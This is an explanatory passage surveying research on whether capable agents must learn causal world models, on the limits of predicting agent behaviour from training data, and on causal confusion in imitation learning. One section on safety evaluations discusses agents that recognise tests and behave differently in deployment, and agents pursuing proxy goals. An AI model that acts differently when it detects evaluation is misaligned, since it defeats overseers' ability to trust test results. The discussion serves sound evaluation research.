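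The idea that a capable agent needs a model of its world goes back at least to 1970, when Conant and Ashby published a theorem titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". As Richens and Everitt point out, the theorem establishes only that some optimal regulator is a deterministic function of the system's state, and a function that gives the same response to every state would qualify.

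### An agent as a map from shifts to policies

A distributional shift is a change in the environment between training and use. Richens and Everitt model these shifts as interventions. An intervention can fix a variable's value, or it can change each value to another regardless of the rest of the environment, for example by moving an object one metre to the left or swapping yes and no. A shift can also be a mixture, which chooses between interventions with set probabilities, and it can hide some of the agent's observations. All these interventions make sense for any causal graph, unlike one that made X depend on Y, which would create a cycle if Y already depended on X.

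The agent learns which shift has occurred and must choose a policy without first practising in the changed environment. We can therefore describe it as a map from shifts to policies. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have received some treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment but can't experiment on the patients. To make good decisions, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases and their symptoms are causally related.

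An agent's regret is the expected utility of the best policy minus the expected utility of its own policy. A robustly capable agent has an optimal policy, and so zero regret, for every distributional shift considered. The theorems assume that the agent is told about the shift, which makes its task easier. They also cover agents that succeed without being told, since those agents could ignore the information.

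The first theorem concerns robustly capable agents that make one decision. For almost all causal influence diagrams that meet its assumptions, the agent's policies under all these shifts determine the causal graph and the probabilities of every variable with a directed path to the utility, including variables the agent never observes.

One assumption is that the agent's decision doesn't influence any part of the environment that affects the utility. This holds for a system that classifies images, but not for a robot that moves things around. Another is that the best policy depends on the environment's probabilities. If one decision were best in all conditions, an agent could cope with every shift without knowing anything about the environment. Recovering the model also requires knowing the utility function and the list of variables, which must include all common causes.

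The words "almost all" exclude finely tuned environments. For example, suppose X affects only how widely Y varies around zero, and the utility is the decision plus Y. Changing X never changes the expected utility, so no optimal policy reveals X's influence on Y.

### How a flip in behaviour reveals a probability

Suppose an agent guesses whether Y is 0 or 1 without seeing it, and earns 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. Y equals 1 with probability 0.2, and an outsider wants to infer this probability from the agent's guesses. Normally the agent guesses 0, so the outsider can infer only that the probability is at most one half.

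The outsider now forces Y to 1 with probability q, leaves it alone otherwise, and tells the agent what q is. The chance that Y equals 1 becomes

q + (1 − q) × 0.2

The best guess flips from 0 to 1 when this chance reaches one half, which happens at q = 0.375. An outsider who sees the flip there can solve q + (1 − q)p = 0.5 for the unknown probability p:

p = (0.5 − 0.375) / (1 − 0.375) = 0.2

To find arrows, the outsider repeats the procedure while holding another variable, X, at different values. Suppose the flip comes at 0.375 when X is 0 and at 0.167 when X is 1. By the same formula, Y equals 1 with probability 0.2 in the first case and 0.4 in the second. If the outsider holds every other variable fixed, this difference shows that X influences Y directly.

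The method also works for variables further back. Suppose W influences X, and nobody can observe X. The outsider sets W to 1, leaves X alone, and sees the flip at q = 0.286, so Y equals 1 with probability 0.3. This is halfway between 0.2 and 0.4, so X must equal 1 half the time when W is 1. The outsider can recover one variable after another by working backwards from the utility in this way.

Some variables, such as a symptom of a disease, matter only as information. For these, the outsider hides the agent's other observations and looks for the flip in the decisions the agent makes after seeing a particular value of the symptom.

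### Agents with some regret

Real agents are rarely optimal, but under the second theorem the outsider can still recover an approximate model if the agent's regret is at most δ under every shift. The errors in the model's probabilities grow in proportion to δ when δ is small.

In the guessing game, an agent with a regret of up to 0.08 may flip when the chance that Y equals 1 is anywhere between 0.46 and 0.54. The outsider can then only confine each probability to a range:

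| Value of X | q at which the guess flips | Chance that Y = 1, if regret is zero | Chance that Y = 1, if regret is up to 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.375 | 0.2 | 0.14 to 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.4 | 0.35 to 0.45 |

The two ranges don't overlap, so the outsider can still be sure that X influences Y. If X changed the chance only from 0.2 to 0.22, the ranges would overlap and the outsider would leave out the arrow from X to Y. The recovered graph can therefore miss weak influences, but it contains no false arrows.

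Richens and Everitt tested a version of the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments. Each had a decision with two options and two hidden variables, one of which influenced the other. The procedure had to find the direction of that influence and the probabilities. The simulated agent chose at random between the two options whenever the worse one was within its regret bound. The procedure found the right direction in about 90% of the environments, compared with half for guessing, when the bound was 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two options before any shift.

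The simulation shows that, in tiny environments, the procedure still works when the agent's regret is fairly large. It doesn't show that training produces such agents, because the researchers calculated the agent's decisions from the true model.

### What the recovered model can answer

The third theorem is the converse of the other two. An agent with the exact causal model can calculate each decision's expected utility under any shift and choose the best. With an approximate model, regret grows in proportion to the model's errors. The same calculation works for any other utility that depends on the model's variables. An agent that has learned to cope with every shift in one task therefore has, in principle, the information it needs for many other tasks in the same environment.

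The theorems also limit what training can achieve. Suppose the training data show only how often a disease and a symptom occur together. These data don't show which causes which, but that matters after a shift. If the disease causes the symptom, a vaccine against the disease makes the symptom rarer, while a drug that suppresses the symptom leaves the disease as common as before. No learning algorithm can guarantee low regret under both kinds of shift unless its data or assumptions determine which causes which. Training in many environments rewards an agent for learning a causal model, but this doesn't help if the data can't identify one.

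Richens and Everitt suggest that capable agents could supply the causal models that formal definitions of harm, intention and deception require. Their theorems don't prove this for harm, because the recovered model predicts the effects of interventions, whereas harm depends on counterfactuals. A treatment that saves as many patients as it kills can lead to the same optimal policies as one that does nothing, so an outsider could not tell from those policies which treatment was harmful.

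### Decisions that affect the environment

The first assumption excludes agents that act on their environment, including most of those that raise safety concerns. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, prove that the result also holds when the agent's decision affects its utility through the environment.

Ceriscioli and Mohan's workshop paper *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* gives an example. A decision influences B, and the agent earns 1 if its decision equals another variable, A. The outsider wants to know whether B influences A. Setting B from outside stops the decision from influencing it, which leaves the same kind of guessing game as before. From the flip points, the outsider learns that A equals 0 with probability 0.7 when B is set to 0 and with probability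 0.1 when B is set to 1, so B influences A.

The workshop version drops one assumption but adds another: the outsider must already know which variables the decision directly influences, and with what probabilities. For a single decision, the procedure therefore recovers the rest of the environment but not the direct effects of the agent's action, which a safety researcher might most want to know.

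This restriction is weaker for agents that act repeatedly. The outsider examines two consecutive time steps and treats the earlier decision as an ordinary variable with a known policy. Only effects within the same time step have to be known in advance, and the procedure recovers the effects on the next step. But if the environment's rules change over time, examining only two steps can give the wrong answer. Ceriscioli and Mohan describe an irrigation system that doesn't affect soil moisture in the rainy season, so an outsider who examined two rainy days would wrongly conclude that it never does.

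The workshop paper also covers environments with several agents. If one agent is robustly capable and the others follow fixed policies, the outsider can recover the causal model from that agent and use it to calculate optimal policies for the others.

### Many goals in a fixed environment

An agent can also be general by pursuing many goals in an environment that stays the same. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that succeeds at enough multi-step goals must have learned to predict its environment. By contrast, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour doesn't require an explicit representation of the world, because the world is its own best model.

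The agent sees the full state of the environment, and each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. Each goal the agent receives is a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either carry out a series of repairs or find an engineer. The depth n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. If the agent's failure rate is δ, its chance of reaching any goal up to that depth is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

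Richens and colleagues recover the probabilities by giving the agent either-or goals and watching which option it pursues. Suppose an action leads to some outcome with probability 0.2. The agent must take the action 50 times and commit in advance to getting the outcome either at most k times or more than k times. An optimal agent chooses "more than k" for every k up to 9 and "at most k" from 10 onwards, so the probability must be near 10/50. The repeated attempts serve the same purpose as the known probability q in the guessing game.

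If P is the true probability of a transition, the error of the recovered estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.2, an agent that performs optimally on goals of depth 201 yields an estimate within 0.04 of the true value. An agent with a failure rate of 75% yields the same accuracy on goals of depth 801. An agent therefore needs an accurate model to handle long goals, even if it often fails at them.

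The bound is much weaker for rare events. If an accident has a probability of 0.001, the first of these agents gives an estimate with an error of up to 0.003, three times the probability. The theorem therefore doesn't require the agent to have learned whether the accident can happen.

Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes are an exception to the rule that capable agents must learn how their world works. Richens and colleagues prove that even if such an agent always decides optimally, its decisions are compatible with any value of a transition probability from 0 to 1. If the agent prefers one action to another, the first is at least as likely to succeed, but both could be almost certain to succeed or almost certain to fail.

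Agents in one experiment were trained on random movements through an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They failed completely at some goals of every depth tested, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. In this small environment, though, good average performance was enough for the recovered probabilities to be accurate on average. The average error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle goals of greater depth n.

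An agent needs less causal knowledge to cope with new goals than with new environments. Suppose a motor overheats and a warning light comes on in the same time step. An agent that knows how likely each combination of motor and light states is after each action can plan for any goal involving the two, without knowing which causes the other. But if somebody changes the environment by disconnecting the light, the agent has to know that this won't cool the motor.

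### When nobody announces the shift

In all these theorems, the outsider varies a shift or goal that the agent knows about and compares the resulting policies. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) instead studies agents that have to work out from experience which environment they are in. Anything such an agent knows about its environment has to be in its memory.

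Suppose a robot delivers parcels in two buildings. It reaches a junction that looks the same in both, but has to turn left in one building and right in the other. A robot that does well in both must arrive at the junction with different memories. Yamin and colleagues prove a lower bound on how different the memories must be. If the robot reaches the junction at the same step t in both buildings, the distance between the two probability distributions over its memory is at least

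1 − 2ε / (ργ<sup>t</sup>g)

where ε is the most the robot loses compared with an optimal policy, ρ is the least chance that a good policy reaches the junction, γ<sup>t</sup> is the weight given to rewards at that step, and g is the cost of a wrong turn. The distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. If every good policy reaches the junction, the weight is 0.8, a wrong turn costs 10 and the robot loses at most 1, the distance is at least 0.75.

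This theorem concerns the agent's internal state as well as its behaviour, but it shows only that the memory distinguishes the two buildings, which takes just one bit. A second theorem shows that the probabilities of the next state can be approximately decoded from memory if the memory is enough to predict how well each action would serve a rich set of test goals. This assumption is close to the conclusion, because the value of an action for a test goal is an average over the next states it might lead to. An agent that can predict enough of these averages already has most of the information in the transition probabilities.

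Conversely, a causal model helps an agent that doesn't know what has changed. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026), in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, describe a planner that has a causal model and a set of possible shifts. It jointly estimates the current state and the shift, updating the estimate after every observation. They prove that the value of the best plan keeps the mathematical form that standard planning algorithms rely on, so those algorithms still apply.

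The planner may never learn exactly what happened, because different changes can have the same effect. If a fair coin starts landing heads 75% of the time, somebody may be turning half of the tails into heads, or all of the tails into heads and half of the original heads into tails.

### Is the model inside the agent?

One objection is that most of these theorems describe what someone could extract from a policy by querying it under every shift or goal, not what the agent stores or how it reaches its decisions. A device containing only the rule "guess 1 if q exceeds 0.375" could play the guessing game perfectly. Anyone who knows the payoffs can derive the probability of 0.2 from this rule, but the device doesn't store that probability separately or calculate anything with it.

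Richens and Everitt largely accept this. They call the policy and the causal model "informationally equivalent", meaning that each can be derived from the other. *General agents contain world models*, by Richens and colleagues, states that its theorem proves that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. In a large environment, storing a separate rule for every shift would take an enormous amount of space. A system of limited size that copes with every shift therefore probably calculates its decisions from something more compact, but the theorems do not cover size.

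Evidence about what a system contains has to come from examining its internals. Richens and Everitt cite an experiment by Li and colleagues on a language model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model's internal activity represented the state of the board, and when the researchers altered that representation, the predicted moves changed to match. Such experiments are still ambiguous, because researchers usually train a second model to read the representation, and some of the knowledge may be in that second model.

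Even the claim that the agent has "learned" a causal model depends on the agent responding to a shift without new data. An outsider could use the same procedure to recover the same causal model from an agent that tries out decisions after each shift and keeps the ones that work. But the information would then come from the trials, and the agent might not have had it beforehand.

The procedure can also recover a false belief. If the agent wrongly thinks that Y equals 1 with probability 0.3, its guess flips at q = 0.286, and an outsider who assumes low regret will infer 0.3. A safety researcher may find this false belief more useful to know than the true probability, because it predicts what the agent will do. Richens and colleagues show that their method recovers an agent's own model of the world if its decisions are nearly optimal according to that model, but this assumes that the agent has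 one. Ceriscioli (2026), in *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents*, plans to study how to extract the causal beliefs of suboptimal agents. This could help researchers find out which parts of its environment an agent considers safe to manipulate, which could in turn help to limit power-seeking.

All these methods need very many queries. The procedure in Ceriscioli and Mohan's workshop paper assumes that the outsider can intervene on every variable, and its running time grows exponentially with the number of variables. Developers of a real system observe its decisions in far fewer conditions, and many different causal models may fit these observations.

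## How far does observed behaviour predict behaviour in new conditions?

Developers mostly see an agent's decisions in its training conditions and have to infer what it would do elsewhere. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how much can be inferred. An outsider can recover an agent's causal model by watching it adapt to many shifts in its environment, but many different models fit the behaviour seen in training alone. Bellot and colleagues ask which decisions the agent would reject under all of those models.

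### Grounding and predictability

The agent is described by an internal model, a structural causal model of what it expects to follow from its decisions. This model only has to fit the agent's behaviour and is not a claim about the agent's cognition. It contains the decision, the information the agent has when deciding, a utility Y between 0 and 1, and any other relevant variables. The agent picks the decision with the highest expected utility according to this model, which may differ from the true causal model.

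An agent is grounded in an environment if its internal model correctly predicts the effects of every decision there:

P̂<sub>d</sub>(V) = P<sub>d</sub>(V) for every decision d

Here P<sub>d</sub>(V) is the true probability distribution of all the variables when the decision is set to d, and P̂<sub>d</sub>(V) is the distribution in the agent's model. Bellot and colleagues think this assumption is reasonable for an agent that learned by reinforcement learning in that environment. They also assume that the observer knows P<sub>d</sub>(V) for every decision. This requires positivity, which means that every combination the observer wants to ask about has some chance of appearing in the data. Such data can come from an agent that explores during training, but not from one that always does the same thing.

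The observer can calculate which decision a grounded agent prefers in the training environment, but after a shift the agent's preference may depend on its internal model. The preference gap between decisions d and d′ is the expected utility of d minus that of d′, according to the agent's model of the new environment. If the gap is above zero in every model that fits the data, the agent will not choose d′. An agent is weakly predictable in a situation if the observer can rule out at least one decision in this way, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one.

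### Two models of the same patients

Suppose an AI system chooses between treatments 0 and 1, and its utility is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 otherwise. Blood pressure, recorded as 0 or 1, also influences recovery. A hidden factor, which could include fitness and attitudes to health, divides patients into five equally common types:

| Patient type | Blood pressure | Recovers on treatment 0 | Recovers on treatment 1 |
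|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no | yes |
| 2 | 0 | no | yes |
| 3 | 0 | yes | no |
| 4 | 1 | yes | yes |
| 5 | 0 | no | no |

Treatment 0 cures 40% of patients and treatment 1 cures 60%, so the system chooses treatment 1. The observer can see how often each combination of blood pressure and recovery occurs under each treatment, but not a patient's type.

The system then moves to patients who also take a second drug, which sets everyone's blood pressure to 1. Types 1 and 4 already had this blood pressure, so their results stay the same. The training data don't show how the other three types would respond. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that both reproduce the first table exactly but disagree about what happens with the second drug:

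| Patient type | Model A, treatment 0 | Model A, treatment 1 | Model B, treatment 0 | Model B, treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | no | no | yes | no |
| 3 | no | yes | yes | no |
| 4 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 5 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Recovery rate | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

A system with model A chooses treatment 1, and a system with model B chooses treatment 0. Both are perfectly competent in training, and no amount of training data would be enough to distinguish them.

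The data still limit how strong the preference can be. Types 1 and 4 make up 40% of patients. They all recover on treatment 1 and half of them recover on treatment 0, which guarantees recovery rates of at least 0.4 and 0.2. Among the remaining 60%, anything from nobody to everybody might recover, so the rates could be as high as 1 and 0.8. The smallest possible preference gaps are therefore:

treatment 1 over treatment 0: 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4

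treatment 0 over treatment 1: 0.2 − 1 = −0.8

Both limits are negative, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. Model B's recovery rates are 0.4 and 0.8, so it attains the first limit. Without data, both limits would be −1. The method comes from work on causal inference by James Robins and Charles Manski around 1990, which showed that data can confine an effect to a range even when they don't identify it.

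### When the data rule out a decision

The first theorem covers any shift that sets some variables Z to fixed values z. In a situation c, the observer can rule out decision d′ if and only if some other decision d satisfies

low(d) − high(d′) > 0

where

low(d) = E<sub>d</sub>[Y | c, z] × P<sub>d</sub>(c, z) / (P<sub>d</sub>(c, z) + 1 − P<sub>d</sub>(z))

high(d′) = (E<sub>d′</sub>[Y | c, z] × P<sub>d′</sub>(c, z) + 1 − P<sub>d′</sub>(z)) / (P<sub>d′</sub>(c, z) + 1 − P<sub>d′</sub>(z))

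P<sub>d</sub>(z) is the share of training cases that already had the new values under decision d, and P<sub>d</sub>(c, z) is the share that were also in situation c. E<sub>d</sub>[Y | c, z] is the average utility of the cases that meet both conditions. The shift will change the remaining cases, a share of 1 − P<sub>d</sub>(z), and the data don't show how those cases will turn out. The first formula assumes the worst for d, that they all end up in situation c with a utility of 0. The second assumes the best for d′, that they all end up there with a utility of 1. To prove that no better test exists, Bellot and colleagues construct an internal model that fits the training data and satisfies both assumptions at once.

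The condition is simpler if the agent has no information about individual cases and its decision doesn't affect Z. Let p be the share of training cases that already had the new values, and let s<sub>d</sub> be the average utility of decision d among them. The observer can then rule out d′ if

s<sub>d</sub> − s<sub>d′</sub> > (1 − p) / p

In the medical example, p is 0.4, so the two recovery rates would have to differ by more than 1.5, but they can differ by at most 1. In this simple setting, the data can rule out a decision only if more than half of the training cases already had the new values.

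With p = 0.9, a difference of just over 0.11 is enough. Suppose three treatments cured 80%, 75% and 50% of the training patients who already had the new blood pressure. The observer could rule out the treatment that cured 50% but couldn't tell which of the other two the system would choose, so the system would be weakly but not strongly predictable.

### What narrows the range

Data from additional environments help if some variables already have their new values there. Suppose a shift will change both blood pressure and diet. In training, 80% of patients already have the new blood pressure and, independently, 80% have the new diet, so 64% have both. We can then rule out a treatment only if recovery rates differ by more than 0.56. If the system is also grounded in an environment where everyone has the new diet, 80% of the patients there match the new conditions, and a difference of just over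 0.25 is enough. Bellot and colleagues prove that adding such environments never makes the bounds looser.

Knowledge of the causal graph can help even more. In both models of the medical example, the patient's type is a confounder because it influences both blood pressure and recovery. If there were no confounder, patients who naturally had a blood pressure of 1 would show what happens when a drug sets it to 1. All of those patients recover on treatment 1 and half recover on treatment 0, so the system would choose treatment 1. Bellot and colleagues show that the range also narrows under the weaker assumption that there is no confounding among patients with the same value of some third, recorded variable.

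Such an assumption has to hold in the agent's internal model as well as in the world. A grounded agent can still believe in a confounder that doesn't exist, since its training may be consistent with the confounder being either present or absent. Bellot and colleagues suggest telling the agent about the causal structure, but the observer then has to trust that the agent has updated its model accordingly.

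### Imperfect agents and vague shifts

Weaker assumptions about the agent or the shift widen the range:

| Assumption in the medical example | Smallest gap, treatment 1 over 0 | Smallest gap, treatment 0 over 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded agent, blood pressure set to 1 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Agent's predictions slightly wrong in training | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| Blood pressure is 1 in 90% of new patients, for unknown reasons | −0.55 | −1 |
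| Agent pursues a proxy for recovery | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Patients differ in some unspecified way | −1 | −1 |

For the second row, Bellot and colleagues let the agent's probabilities differ from the true ones by a total variation distance of up to 0.1, so no event's probability is off by more than 0.1. They found the two figures by random sampling. An agent may also fail to notice small differences in utility. If it reliably rejects a decision only when another is better by more than some amount λ, the smallest gap must exceed λ instead of zero.

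The third row describes a hospital with older patients, where the observer and the agent know how common each blood pressure is but not what has changed it. The figures apply to patients with a blood pressure of 1, and the true limits may be somewhat tighter. In the last row, the agent learns only that something about certain variables has changed, so it could interpret the change in any way. Bellot and colleagues prove that training data never rule out any decision in this case.

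An agent that pursues a proxy, meaning something correlated with its training utility, is a possible case of goal misgeneralisation. If the observer knows nothing about how the proxy relates to the utility, the agent might do anything. Bellot and colleagues assume that whenever a patient in training recovers, the proxy is also satisfied with a probability of at least 0.9. They don't assume that this connection survives the shift. Since 40% of patients in training both have a blood pressure of 1 and recover on treatment 1, the smallest gap in favour of treatment 1 is

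0.9 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.64

This is better than −1, but the formula subtracts 1 from a product of two probabilities, so its result is never positive. This assumption alone therefore can't rule out any decision. To do that, an observer would also need a limit on how often the proxy is satisfied when the patient does not recover.

### What the agent believes about fairness and harm

An internal model also implies beliefs about whether a decision is fair. Bellot and colleagues adapt counterfactual fairness by comparing how well members of a group fare with how well the agent thinks they would have fared had they belonged to another group:

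E[Y<sub>d, z₁</sub> | z₀, c] − E[Y<sub>d</sub> | z₀, c]

Here z₀ is the group they belong to and z₁ is the other group. The training data determine the second term, but the first could be anywhere from 0 to 1. If members of the group have an average utility of 0.7, the difference is between −0.7 and 0.3. The range always includes zero and has a width of 1. Behaviour therefore can't prove that the agent considers its decision unfair, or that it considers it close to fair.

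Another measure, direct discrimination, is the change in utility that would result if the sensitive attribute were changed and all other variables were held fixed. Training data do constrain this measure, but the range of values they allow again always includes zero.

Behaviour reveals more about harm, which is measured here against the default, treatment 0. In training, treatment 1 fails 40% of patients and treatment 0 would cure 40%. These two groups could be identical, overlap partly or not overlap at all, so the agent may believe that treatment 1 harms anywhere from none to 40% of patients. The true figure is 20%, since only type 3 is harmed. But if the default treatment cured 90% of patients and the chosen one cured 60%, every model that fits would imply that the choice harms at least 30%.

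### What a safety evaluation can establish

A behavioural safety evaluation is also an inference from observed conditions to unobserved ones. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), it requires a sample large enough to detect the differences that matter, test inputs representative of deployment, and robustness beyond the particular test items. The bounds of Bellot and colleagues assume unlimited data, so the uncertainty they describe remains however large the sample is. For evaluations whose data can't identify the effect of interest, *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) recommends methods that measure how large the bias could be. One such method is partial identification, which reports the whole range of values for the effect that the data allow.

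In the extreme case, the agent can recognise a test because some signal has one value in every test and another in deployment. Then p is zero, the smallest preference gap is −1, and the tests rule out nothing. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a related result about agents whose behaviour depends on signals that correlate with being tested. Passing a finite set of tests shows only that the agent has one of the policies that comply under those tests, and these policies may differ elsewhere. The agent might behave differently outside the tests because it generalises badly or because doing so serves its goals, and the test results would be the same either way. The theorem follows fairly directly from allowing policies to depend on such a signal, so the important practical question is whether real tests contain one.

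Behavioural tests are still useful on Santos-Grueiro's account, since they can find failures and put bounds on how often a behaviour occurs under the tested conditions. The bounds derived by Bellot and colleagues can also rule out a particular unsafe decision in untested conditions. An evaluator may not need to know exactly what an agent will do if every model that fits the data implies that the agent won't take the dangerous option.

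This kind of guarantee covers only dangers that the utility function penalises, because the agent avoids the excluded decision for its lower expected utility. The calculation also requires data on what happens when the agent takes the dangerous decision, which developers may be unwilling to collect outside a simulation.

However, the bounds may be too pessimistic, because they include every internal model that fits, however contrived. In Model B, for example, the second drug makes treatment 0 work for all three types of patient it affects, and treatment 1 for none of them. If training tends to produce simpler models, agents will be more predictable than the bounds suggest. Bellot and colleagues acknowledge that their results aren't probabilistic and mention work by Bengio and colleagues that weights competing theories by how well the data support them. But the weights also depend on how plausible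 each theory was to begin with, which the training data cannot determine.

Evaluators can also vary the conditions or the agent's goals, as in the procedures that recover a causal model from an agent's choices. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, vary the goals and check the agent's model one step at a time. They argue that long tasks often depend on a few critical steps, such as logging in to a website, and that an agent can succeed with a completely wrong model of everything irrelevant to the task. For a step that succeeds with probability P, they give the agent goals of up to n sub-goals that depend only on P. If its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible, with δ below one half, its choices yield an estimate of P with an error of at most

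(1 / (1 − 2δ)) × (1 / (2(n + 1)) + δP(1 − P))

With P = 0.2, δ = 0.1 and n = 50, this is about 0.03. The procedure takes the true probability as an input, so it certifies that the agent's expectation is accurate but can't be used to find an unknown probability. Lu and colleagues also prove that behaviour doesn't identify the agent's model of steps outside the certified set.

Evaluators can also look for evidence beyond the agent's actions. They can ask a language model what it would do in the new environment, but Bellot and colleagues warn that its answer may not match its behaviour. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) studies this problem in a grid world described in text. It estimates an agent's beliefs from its internal activations and its own reports, infers its preferences from its behaviour, and measures whether its actions are consistent with those beliefs and preferences.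 This tests whether the agent acts on its internal model, as the bounds assume.

Findings about a system's internals may not carry over to new conditions either. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) gives the example of a steering vector (a change to a model's internal activity) that makes the model more honest on one set of prompts. Predicting whether the same change would work on other prompts or in deployment is again a problem of distributional shift, and it requires assumptions about which causal relations stay the same.

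## What must be assumed to learn from demonstrations?

Many internal models can fit an agent's behaviour in training, so its behaviour elsewhere is hard to predict. A similar problem arises when developers train a system on records of what people did. In imitation learning, an expert demonstrates a task and developers train a learner to do the same, usually because nobody can write down a suitable reward. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, trains a model to predict the expert's action from what the learner observes. When the learner is used, its actions replace the expert's, which is an intervention. A model can therefore predict an expert very accurately and still perform badly in the expert's place. This also matters for language models, which are first trained to predict text that people wrote.

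### Copying a correlate of the expert's action

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives an example of two models that learn to drive from the same demonstrations. One sees the road and the dashboard, and the other sees only the road. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. Both models predict the driver's actions well, but only the one that can't see the dashboard drives well. The other has learned to brake when the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking.

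Accurate prediction can hide the mistake, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the driver brakes for 20 consecutive video frames in every 200, and the light in each frame shows whether the brake was on in the previous frame. The rule "brake if the light is on" gives the right answer in 198 of the 200 frames, failing only in the first frame of braking and the first frame after braking ends. But a car that follows this rule and starts with the light off never brakes.

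In this example, the learner can see everything the driver reacts to. It could learn that only the pedestrian matters if it had enough frames with a pedestrian on the road and the light still off. Such frames are rare, so the problem is poor overlap.

De Haan and colleagues tested this on two simple control tasks and three Atari games by adding the previous action to the learner's input, which in the games meant showing it as a symbol on the screen. Learners given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to earn the same reward, or never earned it. In Pong, they predicted the expert's moves better than learners without the symbol but played worse. An earlier driving experiment by Wang and colleagues had a similar result. A model given the car's past positions predicted the expert better than a model without them, but it drove only about half as far and had 6.5 collisions, compared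 with 3.4 for the other model.

### Choosing the inputs by intervention

De Haan and colleagues proposed using experiments to find what causes an expert's actions. They trained one network to imitate the expert from any subset of the inputs by masking inputs at random. Each of the 2<sup>n</sup> subsets of n inputs represents a different hypothesis about what causes the expert's actions. They compared these hypotheses either by running the corresponding policies and recording the total reward, or by asking the expert what to do in situations where the policies disagreed most. To avoid trying every subset, they estimated how much each input contributed to success.

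Running the policies and asking the expert both found the correct inputs in the two control tasks. Running the policies took only tens of attempts. Asking the expert took far fewer queries than DAgger, a standard method from 2011 in which an expert labels the situations the learner reaches. In the Atari games, running the policies helped but asking the expert did not. The method also needs inputs that separate causes from correlates, and image pixels don't separate them.

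*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) notes that these tests used simplified environments with a deliberately added misleading input. The paper addresses one common case, in which the learner copies the previous action, and its method needs no access to the environment during training. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) instead vary the system's initial state in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never masks an input that affects the expert's actions.

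The problem persists in current robots. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), models that control robots from images and verbal instructions are largely insensitive to changes in the instructions. The paper finds that each form of causal confusion has needed its own fix or costly expert queries, and that nobody has shown that a fix for one form works for another. It also reports a dispute about whether the cause is really covariate shift, where the learner reaches situations the expert never did. The two explanations are compatible, since relying on a correlate does no damage until the correlation changes.

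### When the demonstrator knows more

Choosing better inputs doesn't help if the expert acted on something the learner can't observe. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either box, and an expert who knows where it is always opens the correct one. The recordings show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

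A learner that imitates these recordings opens each box half the time, so it finds the prize half the time. A better model could not match the expert's choices more often. *Active Feature Acquisition by Distilling an Oracle Teacher* (2026) makes the general point that a student's maximum agreement with a better-informed teacher depends only on how ambiguous the teacher's action is given what the student sees.

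The learner can also draw a false conclusion from its own choice. When the expert opens the left box, Bayes' rule gives

P(prize on left | opens left) = (½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 0) = 1

This is correct for the expert. But if the learner opens a box at random and applies the same formula, it becomes certain that the prize is in that box.

The prize's location is a confounder, because it influences both the expert's choice and what the expert finds. The learner chooses without knowing the location, so the arrow from location to choice is missing. Its choice is an intervention and says nothing about the location:

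P(prize on left | do(opens left)) = P(prize on left) = ½

### Self-delusion in sequence models

A sequence model predicts the next item from the items before it. When such a model acts, its own past actions become part of the sequence, and it may make predictions as though a knowledgeable expert had chosen those actions. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion.

The error can prevent the learner from correcting itself. In another of their examples, there are five slot machines. The best pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert knows which is best, but chooses it only 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. A learner imitates the expert without knowing the best machine, and happens to start with machine 3, which pays nothing. Its belief that machine 3 is the best should then develop as follows:

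| | Own choice treated as evidence | Own choice treated as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Before choosing | 20% | 20% |
| After choosing machine 3 | 60% | 20% |
| After machine 3 pays nothing | 33% | 8% |

The deluded learner ends up more confident in a machine that has just failed. Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 rounds for each kind of learner. Two of the three deluded learners settled on an inferior machine. All three learners that treated their choices as interventions chose the best machine in at least four of the last five rounds.

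Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, give the example of a language model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". People who name an author usually know who it is, so a name in the text is normally good evidence. The model treats its own guess as the same kind of evidence and continues as though Maxwell were the author. A larger model trained on more of the same text would have the same problem, because the inference is correct for that text. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small when the conversation reveals most of what the writer would have known, and large when it is ambiguous.

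### Corrections on the learner's own attempts

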